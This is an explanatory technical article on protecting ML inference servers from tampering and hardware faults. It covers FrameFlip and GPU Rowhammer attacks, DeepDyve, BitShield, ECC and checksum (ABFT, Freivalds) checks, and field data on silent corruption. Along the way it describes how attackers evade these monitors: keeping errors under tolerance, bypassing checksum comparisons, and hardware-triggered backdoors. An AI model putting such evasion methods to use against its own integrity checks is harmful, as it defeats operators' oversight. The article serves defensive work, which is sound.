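| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.68% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 94.06% | 0.87% | 2.33% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 93.17% | 9.82% | 10.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

Accuracy can fall below random guessing because the altered code makes the same mistake on every request, so a good classifier becomes consistently wrong.

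The attack applies only to models that run on CPUs under Linux or Unix and load OpenBLAS as a shared library, and the attacker's program has to run on the same machine. Li and colleagues carried it out on a desktop processor with 8 GB of memory, tested only image classifiers, and did not explore cuBLAS. The example server multiplies its matrices on GPUs, so the same flip would corrupt only the computations left to the CPU.

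### Why a second model didn't help

Earlier bit-flip attacks changed a model's weights, so most defences check the weights. FrameFlip doesn't change them, so their checksums still match. It also needs fewer flips than two earlier attacks on weights, which needed 11 and 23 to ruin an ImageNet classifier.

A defence called DeepDyve instead checks the main model's answers by running a smaller model beside it and comparing their predictions. If they disagree, DeepDyve runs the main model again in case the fault was temporary. Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve on a traffic-sign classifier. When they flipped bits in the weights, it detected 99.21% of the faults and had no false positives. Under FrameFlip, it treated almost every prediction as a fault, and its false-positive rate was 99.42%.

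Both models were using the same damaged copy of OpenBLAS, so the smaller model could no longer check the main one. Running the main model again didn't help, since the second run used that copy too. If nearly every request raised an alarm, an operator would know that something was badly wrong, but not whether the fault was in the main model, the smaller model or the software beneath them. If the smaller model had used its own statically linked copy of the library, this flip would not have affected it.

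### Hashing the code in memory

The obvious defence is to check the instructions themselves:

1. The operator takes a trusted copy of the library and records a hash of each code page.
2. While the server runs, a checker finds the library's executable range in the process's memory map and reads those pages.
3. The checker hashes each page and compares the result with the recorded hash.

If a page doesn't match, comparing its 4,096 bytes with the trusted copy shows which instruction changed. The method works because the instructions in a modern shared library normally stay the same wherever Linux loads it, and the linker writes any addresses that vary into separate data pages. A debugger can change code pages for innocent reasons, but a production server shouldn't have one attached.

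The checker should read the process's memory instead of the library file. Hashing the file would reveal a change in the page cache, such as FrameFlip's. But if a process changes a library page in its own memory, Linux normally gives it a private copy of the page and leaves the page cache unchanged. The file's hash would then still match the expected value while the process ran altered code.

A bit flip can disable this defence if the comparison runs inside the model's own program, because the comparison is itself code. The early-return example from Chen and colleagues shows this. To count the bits an attacker could choose from, they also flipped every bit in the .text section of 13 compiled models, one at a time, and ran the model after each flip. Each executable had between 11,588 and 45,369 bits that could reduce the model to random guessing on their own, about 2.9% of the total on average.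 About 81% of these flips made the model give the same answer to most inputs.

These results cast doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion to protect only the most vulnerable instructions, for example by keeping them in a secure enclave such as Intel SGX. That might be possible for one OpenBLAS function, but in the compiled models the vulnerable bits were spread throughout the code.

### How BitShield protects its own check

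Chen and colleagues' defence, BitShield (2025), makes its check depend on the code being intact. It tests whether the model reached each prediction in a normal way, and uses a checksum of the code to protect that test.

Suppose a model has to choose between a cat and a dog. For each picture, BitShield does the following:

1. It takes the model's probabilities, *y*, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog.
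2. It measures how far they are from a random guess, *u*, which here is 0.5 for each. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of *uᵢ* ln(*uᵢ*/*yᵢ*) over all classes. In this example it comes to about 0.51.
3. It computes the gradient of that distance, which shows how sensitive the distance is to each weight in the model's last layer. Adding up the absolute values gives a single number.
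4. It raises an alarm if the number is outside the normal range.

The normal range comes from the training data. Before deployment, BitShield runs the training inputs through the model and records the minimum, average and maximum of the number from step 3. It then widens the range by a factor *e*, normally 0.3:

lower limit = minimum − *e* × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + *e* × (maximum − average)

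If the training values ran from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the limits would be 1.1 and 11.5. A flip in the code or the weights that changes how the model reaches its answers will usually push the number outside these limits.

An attacker could still try to disable the test, so BitShield scrambles the numbers it needs. It combines them with the correct checksum of the .text section, which the compiler stored in the program, using XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then computes a fresh checksum of the code and applies XOR again. Two XORs with the same value cancel out, so intact code recovers the original numbers. With four-bit values, it works like this:

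- The number is 1010 and the stored checksum is 0110. The first XOR gives 1100.
- If the code is intact, the fresh checksum is also 0110, and the second XOR gives 1010 again.
- If the code has changed and the fresh checksum is 0111, the second XOR gives 1011, which is wrong.

The wrong numbers go into the gradient calculation and are likely to push its result out of range. An attacker has no single comparison to skip. The compiler also spreads the first XOR across many instructions, so disabling it would take many precise bit flips.

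BitShield includes ordinary checksum comparisons, one before each layer, that deliberately crash the program if the code has changed. An attacker can bypass these checks by flipping a bit, but when they work, they stop the model before it finishes a corrupted calculation.

Chen and colleagues tested three attackers, all with full knowledge of the defence. Two attacked the code, one aiming for the largest loss of accuracy and the other for a small loss that might go unnoticed. The third attacked the weights. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or causing a crash.

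| Attacker | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| code, large loss | 100% | 0% |
| code, small loss | 100% | 0% |
| weights | 96.24% | 7.48% |
| average | 98.75% | 2.49% |

BitShield's reported mitigation rate of 97.51% is an average over the three attackers, and the result for weights was weaker. When the third attacker avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that affected the test, its success rate rose to 15.29%. The researchers simulated the bit flips, based on a survey of 40 DDR4 memory modules. Simulation let them give the attackers better conditions than real memory would, but nobody has yet tried to defeat BitShield with real flips.

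Inference took 2.47% longer on average, with a range of 0.43% to 8.22%. The largest slowdown was in the only model with 1,000 classes, because the test works on the last layer. A language model's last layer has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so the average is a poor estimate of the slowdown for language models. At the normal setting, the test raised no false alarms on ordinary test images in the two models checked for them.

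BitShield is part of the Apache TVM compiler and protects only models compiled into standalone executables, so a server that runs PyTorch with cuBLAS can't simply switch it on. Its checksum, Adler-32, is not a cryptographic hash, so an intruder who could write freely to memory might get around it. Doing so with Rowhammer is difficult because the bits it flips are scattered.

### Signatures for weights

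Weights are easier to check than results because they shouldn't change during inference. The usual defence is to compare signatures (checksums or hashes) of the weights, group by group.

Two systems from 2021 tried to make this checking fast. RADAR used a signature of only two bits for each group of weights, so a small change to a weight could leave the signature the same. If a group failed the check, RADAR set its weights to zero so that the model could continue with a small loss of accuracy. HASHTAG hashed only the layers where bit flips would do the most damage, which left the other layers unchecked.

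RADAR's focus on large changes makes sense because the damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped single bits in the 16-bit weights of five image classifiers. Flipping the highest bit of a weight's exponent cut average accuracy from 71.26% to less than 0.1%. Such a flip multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. Flips in the lower bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

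More recent evidence shows that weight checks still involve a trade-off. Chen and colleagues compared BitShield with earlier defences against attackers who tried to avoid detection:

| Defence | Attacks on weights stopped | Added inference time | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttest | 90.00% | 7.20% | up to 0.09% |
| NeuroPots | 100.00% | 3.93% | 1.38% |
| BitShield | 92.52% | 2.47% | none |

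NeuroPots stopped every attack but slightly reduced the model's accuracy, because it alters the weights. None of the earlier defences protects the code, so an operator using one still needs a separate check for libraries.

A cryptographic hash of every weight avoids the gaps without altering the model, but computing it requires reading all 17.5 GB of weights on each GPU of the example server. The section "What continuous checking costs" covers how often that is practical.

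The reference for such a hash can't always come from the weights file, because a serving program may split matrices between GPUs, join several together or convert them to another format as it loads them. The operator should load a verified file on a trusted server with the same serving settings and record hashes of the resulting weights in GPU memory. The key-value cache can't have a reference hash because it changes with every token. A bit flip there affects an open request and disappears when the server clears that part of the cache.

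### Where to put the checker

A checker can run in several places, each with its own weakness:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own process | can stop a request at once | a change to the process can disable it |
| a separate process or the Linux kernel | doesn't depend on the model's code | an intruder with administrator rights can disable it |
| the hypervisor | out of reach of an administrator inside the virtual machine | can't easily tell which memory belongs to which library |
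| separate hardware | doesn't depend on the server's processor | has to interpret raw memory, and may be slow |

The simplest improvement is to run the checker as a separate process. It should be statically linked, so that an altered page in a shared library can't affect it, and it needs permission to read the model's memory. A checker in the kernel can read every process, but it is harder to write, and a mistake can crash the whole server. Either should be enough to detect random memory errors and most bit flips aimed at the model.

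A hypervisor can also make code pages read-only, so that even the virtual machine's administrator can't write to them. This doesn't stop Rowhammer, which changes memory without writing to it. And the hypervisor relies partly on the virtual machine's own records to locate each library, which an intruder can falsify.

Hardware such as a separate card could read the server's memory directly and report to another machine. But this doesn't work with the confidential virtual machines described in "Verifying files at load and proving it to others", because their encryption keeps out both the hypervisor and other devices. An operator who uses a confidential virtual machine has to run the checker inside it or go without a checker.

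For the example server, a small separate process is a reasonable start. Sending its readings to another machine protects the reference values and leaves a record that a later intruder can't erase. However, someone who controls the server can still fake the readings by sending the old, correct hashes.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

In 2025, Lin and colleagues became the first to show that Rowhammer works on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They could flip eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, and used them to ruin the five image classifiers described above. The weights file on the server's disk stayed intact. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses HBM, a different type of memory.

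Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in 2026. They changed the GPU's page tables rather than the weights. These tables determine which memory each program can use, so an attacker who controls them can read or change anything in GPU memory and, in some cases, take over the host. Signatures on the weights can't prevent this, because the attacker may be able to change the checker too. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* listed only the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3060 as known to be vulnerable.

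Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then caused far more flips and added three cards to the list, the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. They compared the attacks on the A6000, with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per GB of memory |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor caused no flips on the cards the researchers tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. If the example server uses H100s, which have HBM, none of these attacks is known to work on it. This doesn't prove the server is safe, because HBM chips can correct single flips internally, so some may have gone unseen. *GPUBreach* (2026) also notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

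All of these attacks need a program running on the GPU. An operator who shares GPUs with strangers is therefore much more exposed than one who doesn't, although a malicious package could bring such a program onto a private server. Lin and colleagues say that two NVIDIA features, Multi-Instance GPU and Confidential Computing, prevent their attack on another customer's data by keeping different customers out of the same memory bank. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

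### What error-correcting memory stops

NVIDIA's main advice has been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. When the GPU reads the data, it recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of differences from the stored ones shows which bit flipped.

The A6000 appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The outcome depends on how many of those 16 bytes' bits have flipped:

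- **One flip:** the GPU corrects it and adds one to a counter.
- **Two flips:** the GPU detects the error but can't correct it. On the A6000, all running programs stop and someone has to reset the card.
- **Three or more flips:** the pattern can look like a single flip somewhere else. The GPU then "corrects" the wrong bit and carries on with bad data.

ECC would have corrected the single-bit flips in GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory (roughly 3 GB), so many owners leave it off. The H100's internal correction is on by default.

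GPUThor showed that ECC isn't enough to protect the A6000. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption in four memory banks. The silent corruption let them gain administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and Sims had reported that turning it on could help against the earlier attacks. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, NVIDIA's notice of 21 August recommended combining ECC with isolation.

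ECC is still worth its overhead on a vulnerable card, partly because NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool shows how many errors ECC has corrected. An attack that relies on rare double or triple flips will normally cause many single flips first, and even the silent corruption in the GPUThor tests appeared as a corrected error. A sudden rise in the count can therefore warn an operator, and checking it adds almost no work for the GPU.

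A rise in the error counter doesn't prove an attack, because ageing memory also causes errors. Lin and colleagues also found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. A second sign is row remapping, in which the GPU retires a damaged row of memory and uses a spare. This happens only after an uncorrectable error, so it misses silent corruption. On the A6000, the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank flags the card for replacement.

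### Code on the GPU

A matrix-multiplication kernel's instructions are also stored in GPU memory, so a bit flip could in principle change them much as FrameFlip changed OpenBLAS. The published GPU attacks targeted weights and page tables, and it is unknown how much damage one flipped bit in a cuBLAS kernel would do.

Checking these instructions is harder than checking OpenBLAS. A hash of the cuBLAS library in the host's memory doesn't cover them. CUDA lets a program copy weights back to the host, but it has no standard function for copying back a loaded kernel's instructions.

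SAGE, a 2023 research system, had an NVIDIA A100 compute a checksum that covered the checking code itself, and timed the computation. Hiding a change takes extra steps, so a tampered GPU should finish late. The check must have the whole GPU to itself, because an attacker could otherwise use spare capacity to hide the extra steps. An inference server would therefore have to stop serving requests during each check.

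Restarting the server process makes the driver reload the kernels from the host, which should replace a damaged instruction but also destroys the evidence. Between restarts, the practical way to detect altered GPU code is to check its results with the methods in "Checking the arithmetic itself".

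## Checking the arithmetic itself

An operator who can't read a kernel's instructions can still check its results. Repeating every multiplication would double the work, but predicting the sums of a matrix product's rows and columns takes much less computation than calculating the product. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, compares these predicted sums with the actual ones. It works the same way whether the wrong result comes from a defective chip, a miscompiled kernel or a flipped bit.

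### Predicting the sums

Suppose C = AB. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of C is the sum of Aᵢₚ × Bₚⱼ over all *p*. To get the sum of column *j*, we add these entries over all *i* as well, and the order of the two additions makes no difference:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σₚ Aᵢₚ Bₚⱼ = Σₚ (Σᵢ Aᵢₚ) Bₚⱼ

The part in brackets is the sum of column *p* of A. Multiplying the column sums of A by B therefore gives the column sums of C. By the same argument, multiplying A by the row sums of B gives the row sums of C.

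Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner pair of brackets is a row. Their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and the row sums of B are 11 and 15. Now suppose a fault changes the 43 in C to 44:

| Sum | Predicted from A and B | Correct C | C with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| column 1 | 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 | 62 | 63 |
| column 2 | 4×6 + 6×8 = 72 | 72 | 72 |
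| row 1 | 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 | 41 | 41 |
| row 2 | 3×11 + 4×15 = 93 | 93 | 94 |

Column 1 and row 2 fail, and they cross at the incorrect entry. Both sums are too high by 1, so the program can subtract 1 and restore the 43 without repeating the multiplication. Several errors at once are harder to locate. For example, two equal errors in different rows and columns make two rows and two columns fail, and these cross at four places. Some systems therefore compute only one set of sums and repeat the multiplication if any sum is wrong.

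### Storing sums before deployment

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, which makes the check much cheaper. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* with *k* entries by a weight matrix W with *k* rows and *n* columns to produce an output *y* with *n* entries. Before deployment, the operator adds up each row of W and stores the sums, r₁ to rₖ. For each request, the checker then tests whether

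y₁ + … + yₙ = x₁r₁ + … + xₖrₖ

The check takes about 2*k* + *n* additions and multiplications, while the product takes about 2*kn*. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 25,000 operations and the product takes about 134 million. Without the stored sums, the checker would have to add up all the weights again, which takes half as many operations as multiplying a single input by them.

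Stored sums also detect changes to the weights. If B from the example is the weight matrix and the input is (1, 2), the output is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The stored row sums of 11 and 15 give the same total, 1×11 + 2×15 = 41. If someone changes the 5 in B to 6, the output becomes (20, 22), which adds up to 42 and no longer matches the stored sums' total. A checker that recomputed the row sums from the altered matrix would miss the change, because the new sums of 12 and 15 also give 42.

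This test is weaker than hashing the weights, which detects any change. An altered weight doesn't affect the sum if the matching input entry is zero, and a small change can be lost in rounding. But hashing requires reading every weight, whereas the stored sums allow the weights to be tested each time the model uses them.

Some matrix products have no fixed matrix. In the attention step, where a language model relates each token to earlier ones, both matrices depend on the request, so the operator can't compute and store their sums in advance.

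### Errors that cancel

A change that leaves every row and column sum the same will pass the basic check. If someone replaces C with [[18, 23], [44, 49]], all four entries are wrong, but the columns still sum to 62 and 72 and the rows to 41 and 93. Random faults rarely preserve all the sums, but an attacker can choose changes that do.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way around this in 1977. The checker multiplies the entries of each row by random coefficients, *s*, before adding them up, and tests whether C*s* = A(B*s*). With coefficients 3 and 7, the first row of the correct product gives 19×3 + 22×7 = 211. The first row of the altered product gives 18×3 + 23×7 = 215, so the altered product fails the check.

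If C is wrong, C − AB has at least one nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. For any choice of the other coefficients, at most one value of sⱼ makes the errors in row *i* cancel. If the checker chooses each coefficient at random from a set of *N* values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*N*. Repeating the check *t* times with fresh coefficients lowers this bound to 1/*N*ᵗ. For square matrices with *n* rows, one check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the product.

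The coefficients have to stay secret. An attacker who knew they were 3 and 7 could add 7 to the first entry of a row and subtract 3 from the second without changing the weighted sum. In an ordinary row sum, every coefficient is 1, so everybody knows the coefficients.

The operator can still do most of the computation in advance by calculating W*s* once and storing it with *s*, both out of the attacker's reach. But each reuse of the same coefficients gives an attacker another chance to get a wrong product past the check. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) note in *Slalom* that the probability of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. The example server's model might have 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, or 560 checks per token. With about 16.8 million possible values for each coefficient, the upper bound on that probability would reach 1 after about 30,000 tokens,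 so it would no longer guarantee anything. If the operator also checked each product with a second set of coefficients, the probability that a wrong product had passed both checks would be at most about 2 in a million, even after a million tokens.

### Checking an untrusted GPU

Tramèr and Boneh used Freivalds' check to run a neural network on a GPU that they assumed might be malicious. The trusted part of their system, Slalom, was an Intel SGX enclave. It was far too slow to do all the multiplications itself, so it worked like this:

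1. Before any requests arrive, the enclave chooses secret coefficients *s* and computes W*s* for each layer.
2. For each layer, the enclave sends the input to the GPU, which returns the product.
3. The enclave checks the product using *s* and W*s*, and stops if the check fails.
4. If the check passes, the enclave computes the rest of the layer itself and moves on to the next one.

Step 4 is a small part of the computation, about 1.5% in VGG16, one of the image classifiers they tested. The enclave also no longer needed the full weights, which reduced the memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB, within the 128 MB that SGX offered at the time.

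Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave could alone. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so checking still slowed the work considerably.

The mathematical guarantee requires exact arithmetic. Slalom therefore converted weights and inputs to whole numbers and did its checks modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. The example server uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, so it would need either a similar conversion or a tolerance for rounding, and the guarantee would not cover errors within that tolerance. The server would also have to send data back and forth between the enclave and the GPUs at every layer, and it would have no precomputed sums for the attention products.

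### Setting the tolerance

Because of rounding, the check needs a tolerance for differences between the predicted and actual sums. The traditional tolerance is proportional to *ku*, where *k* is the number of products added for each entry and *u* is the relative spacing of numbers in the format. The mathematics behind it applies only if *ku* is at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, worked out its value for a model with *k* = 4,096:

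| Format | *ku* |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0005 |
| float16 | about 4 |
| bfloat16 | about 32 |

Language models normally use the 16-bit formats, for which this tolerance is not justified. When Ma and colleagues tried it with bfloat16, it produced false alarms on healthy machines.

GPUs are more accurate than this calculation assumes. Tensor cores usually take 16-bit inputs but add the products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. *V-ABFT* (2026) therefore bases its tolerance on the precision of the additions and the output. Even with 8-bit inputs, the relative rounding error was only about 0.001 when the output was float16.

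The checker can do better still by adding up the 32-bit values before the GPU rounds them. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built this into AEGIS, a system for detecting hardware errors in ByteDance's training jobs. They added artificial errors to compare the two methods. Sums of the 32-bit values revealed almost all errors as large as the usual rounding difference, while sums of the rounded bfloat16 values did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. However, a sum taken before rounding can't reveal errors that occur afterwards, such as a bit flipping while the GPU writes the result to memory.

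An operator can also set the tolerance by measurement. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, ran 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications on a healthy NVIDIA T4 GPU and recorded the difference for every row, about 80 million rows. He fitted a statistical distribution to the largest differences and used it to choose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. The result applies only to that combination of GPU, software and matrix shape.

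At a false alarm rate of one in a million per multiplication, the example model's 560 multiplications per token would produce a false alarm about once every 1,800 generation steps, or once a minute at 30 steps per second. When a sum fails, the first response should therefore be to repeat the computation. AEGIS saves the row with the largest difference, repeats its calculation later and reports an error only if the results differ in at least one bit. This works only with kernels that always add in the same order.

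### What hides beneath the tolerance

Khosla then flipped bits in finished products to see which errors his tolerance would catch. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale, and fraction bits that hold its digits. The position of the flipped bit mattered far more than the size of the matrix:

| Flipped bits | Caught after one flip | Caught after four flips |
|---|---|---|
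| upper exponent | 83% | 100% |
| lower exponent | 69% | 98% |
| sign | 78% | 100% |
| upper fraction | 5% | 12% |
| lower fraction | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of catching 90% of single exponent flips, but the check caught only 76%. The errors it always missed changed an entry by between 0.4% and 3%. An attacker who kept every change within that range would have a good chance of going unnoticed, although it is unclear how much harm such small changes could do.

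Khosla also found a bug in his own analysis that anyone writing such a check could repeat. A large error can make a sum overflow, and the difference between the sums may then be "not a number", a special floating-point value. A test of whether this value is greater than the tolerance is always false, so the worst errors pass. The bug had understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. A checker has to treat any difference that isn't an ordinary number as a failure.

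Errors that the checks miss can still affect a model's answers. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026), Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues flipped bits in the layer outputs of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most flips didn't change the generated text, but some undetected ones did, including flips in the lower fraction bits. The key-value cache is part of the reason. Once it holds a wrong value, the model reuses that value for every later token of the request, and each later multiplication is correct for the input it receives. With the cache off, fewer faults changed the text.

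### The added time

Some neural network layers keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while others spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, which leaves room for ABFT's extra calculations. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, therefore chose a different form of ABFT for each kind of layer. This reduced the added time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with traditional ABFT.

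Newer measurements cover language models:

| Check | Where measured | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| ABFT (Altenbernd and colleagues) | inference, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | about 6–13% |
| size limit on outputs (Altenbernd and colleagues) | same | under 5% |
| AEGIS with row sums (Lei and colleagues) | training, up to 1,024 GPUs | 1.6% on average, at most 2.1% |
| AEGIS with row and column sums (Lei and colleagues) | same | 2.4% on average, at most 2.6% |
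| AEGIS checking a sample of products (Lei and colleagues) | training in production, about 10,000 GPUs | 0.86% |

The figures for inference don't include the time to calculate the tolerance. They are higher partly because a server generating text may process only a few rows at a time, which makes the check a larger share of the work. When the server handled 64 requests together, the time added by ABFT fell to nearly the time added by the size limit.

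The size limit comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, under which an entry of a product can't be larger than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B. (The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) In the earlier example, the 43 comes from the row (3, 4), with length 5, and the column (5, 7), with length about 8.60. The limit is 43.01, so the check would catch a change to 44. But to save memory, Altenbernd and colleagues used one limit for the whole matrix, based on its longest row and column. Here that limit is 5 × 10 = 50, so the check would miss the 44.

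Even this loose limit caught 99% as many faults as ABFT in the layers of the four ordinary models. It did much worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. In the layer that chooses the subnetworks, the limit caught only 55% as many faults as ABFT. A small error there can send a token to the wrong subnetwork without making any value unusually large.

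Attention is harder to check. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, combines both attention products and the steps between them without writing the intermediate results to memory, so a separate checker cannot read them. Altenbernd and colleagues left the attention products out of their tests.

The check can instead go inside the kernel. *FT-Transformer* (2025) arranges its sums to match the way tensor cores divide data among threads. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) accumulates a predicted sum for each query (the vector a token uses to look up earlier tokens) as FlashAttention-2 runs. This method is designed for a new hardware accelerator, so the operator of an existing GPU server can't simply install it.

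AEGIS has a check for attention that takes less computation. For each token, the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so two of the matrices that training computes must have the same column sums. The check works only in training because inference never computes these matrices.

Some servers convert a model to integers to save memory and time. Integer sums are exact, so checking them requires no tolerance for rounding error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests several such checks on an H100. One of them, TR-ABFT, divides sums by 239 and compares the remainders. A single flipped bit changes an integer by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so the remainder always changes, but multiple errors can cancel out.

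### How often hardware gets it wrong

The first detailed reports from large data centres concerned CPUs. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced corrupted application data to a processor that executed some instructions incorrectly. The processor's error reporting had recorded nothing. Facebook had run tests for such faults on hundreds of thousands of machines. The same year, engineers at Google traced wrong results to manufacturing defects in individual processor cores.

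ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarising later research by Meta, reports about one fault per thousand devices. Cosmic rays have historically caused errors in about one device in a million, so most of the faults come from defective chips, which can keep making mistakes.

Training runs provide most of the evidence for GPUs and other AI chips. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), there were 419 unexpected interruptions in that period, on 16,384 GPUs. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred once every week or two while it trained Gemini.

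AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is about one every eight days, close to Google's estimate. For the example server's eight GPUs, it would be one every 28 years. But the average is misleading for a single server, because most servers would have no faulty GPU, and a server with one could have repeated errors. The true rate may be higher, since AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix products.

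Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the GPUs. When the researchers repeated the job that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs.

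Many faults also depend on the data. Lei and colleagues found a GPU that multiplied incorrectly only when the inputs fell in certain ranges. It would have passed a stress test that used other numbers, which is a strong reason to check real requests as they happen.

ABFT's ability to detect these real faults is less clear. Ma and colleagues had access to 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service, and ABFT regularly raised an alarm on only one. Many of the errors may have been too small to exceed the check's tolerance, or may have occurred outside the matrix products. The check may also have hidden some faults, because it slowed the machines down and the faults seemed to depend on heavy use. Ma and colleagues also ran this test in 32-bit precision, so the workload differed from normal training.

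AEGIS had more success, mostly with a method other than ABFT. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. AEGIS compares the two results bit for bit, which revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. ABFT's sums, including warnings about unusually large differences, revealed the other six. An inference server doesn't normally compute anything twice, so its operator would have to repeat work specifically for this check, as in the whole-model replay in "Comparing outputs with a trusted reference".

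Faulty hardware can have no visible effect, or it can make a model fail completely at some tasks. Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible training failure. When Ma and colleagues trained models on the faulty machines, the usual measure of progress looked the same as on a healthy machine, even though the weights drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on these machines answered questions about as well as one fine-tuned on a healthy machine. But one machine produced models with zero accuracy on two of the six tasks, compared with about 91% and 87% on healthy hardware.

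There is much less field evidence for inference than for training. A single wrong answer does not damage the weights, but it also leaves investigators little to find.

### What still passes

The malicious torchtriton and LiteLLM packages would have passed every check in this section, because they stole data and left the arithmetic alone.

ABFT also detects errors only in the operations it checks. The sums don't test the GPU units for complex mathematical functions, which Zheng and colleagues found failed more often than tensor cores. AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error was outside the model's main layers. Code that changes a user's text before the first layer, or changes which token is chosen after the last layer, would also go unnoticed. In each of these cases, the matrix products can be correct for their inputs.

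Like DeepDyve's smaller model, the check can fail if it depends on the corrupted library. Suppose an altered library returns zero for every product. The output C and its sum will then be zero. If the checker uses the same library to compute the predicted sum, that will also be zero, and the two sums will match. The checker should therefore use its own separately compiled code, with sums that a trusted machine computed in advance. This is practical because the calculation takes only a few lines of code.

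Separate code helps less if a GPU is defective, because the same faulty circuit may compute both the product and the check. An error is still unlikely to change both sums by the same amount, but comparing them on the CPU or another GPU is safer. The fastest checks are built into the multiplication kernel, so they help detect faulty hardware but don't protect against someone who can replace the kernel.

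## Comparing outputs with a trusted reference

Comparing a model's finished output with a trusted system's output checks the whole path from the user's text to the answer, including the routing of the request and the choice of each token. But the comparison has to allow for more legitimate variation, because a tiny rounding difference early in the computation can change the words in the output.

### Canaries, second backends and replays

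A canary input is a fixed test request with a known answer. The operator runs a set of these requests on a server that has passed the earlier checks and saves the results. The operator then sends the same requests to the live system at regular intervals, and a separate program compares the new results with the saved ones. Canaries should enter the system the way customers' requests do, so that they test the routing too. The comparison can't detect a fault that the trusted server already had.

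In a cross-backend comparison, the operator runs the same input through two independent implementations, for example cuBLAS on a GPU and OpenBLAS on a CPU. This needs no saved answers, so every test can use a new input. Truly independent implementations are hard to find, however. DeepDyve's two models failed together because they shared one copy of OpenBLAS. Even with separate libraries, both sides usually use the same weights and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the comparison misses faults in those.

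A disagreement between backends doesn't prove tampering. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed that chosen inputs can amplify the small differences between libraries that haven't been tampered with, such as Intel MKL and NVIDIA's libraries. Anyone who can submit test inputs could therefore cause false alarms. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on how a particular GPU groups its sums. An operator who tests a model on one type of GPU and deploys it on another could miss the backdoor.

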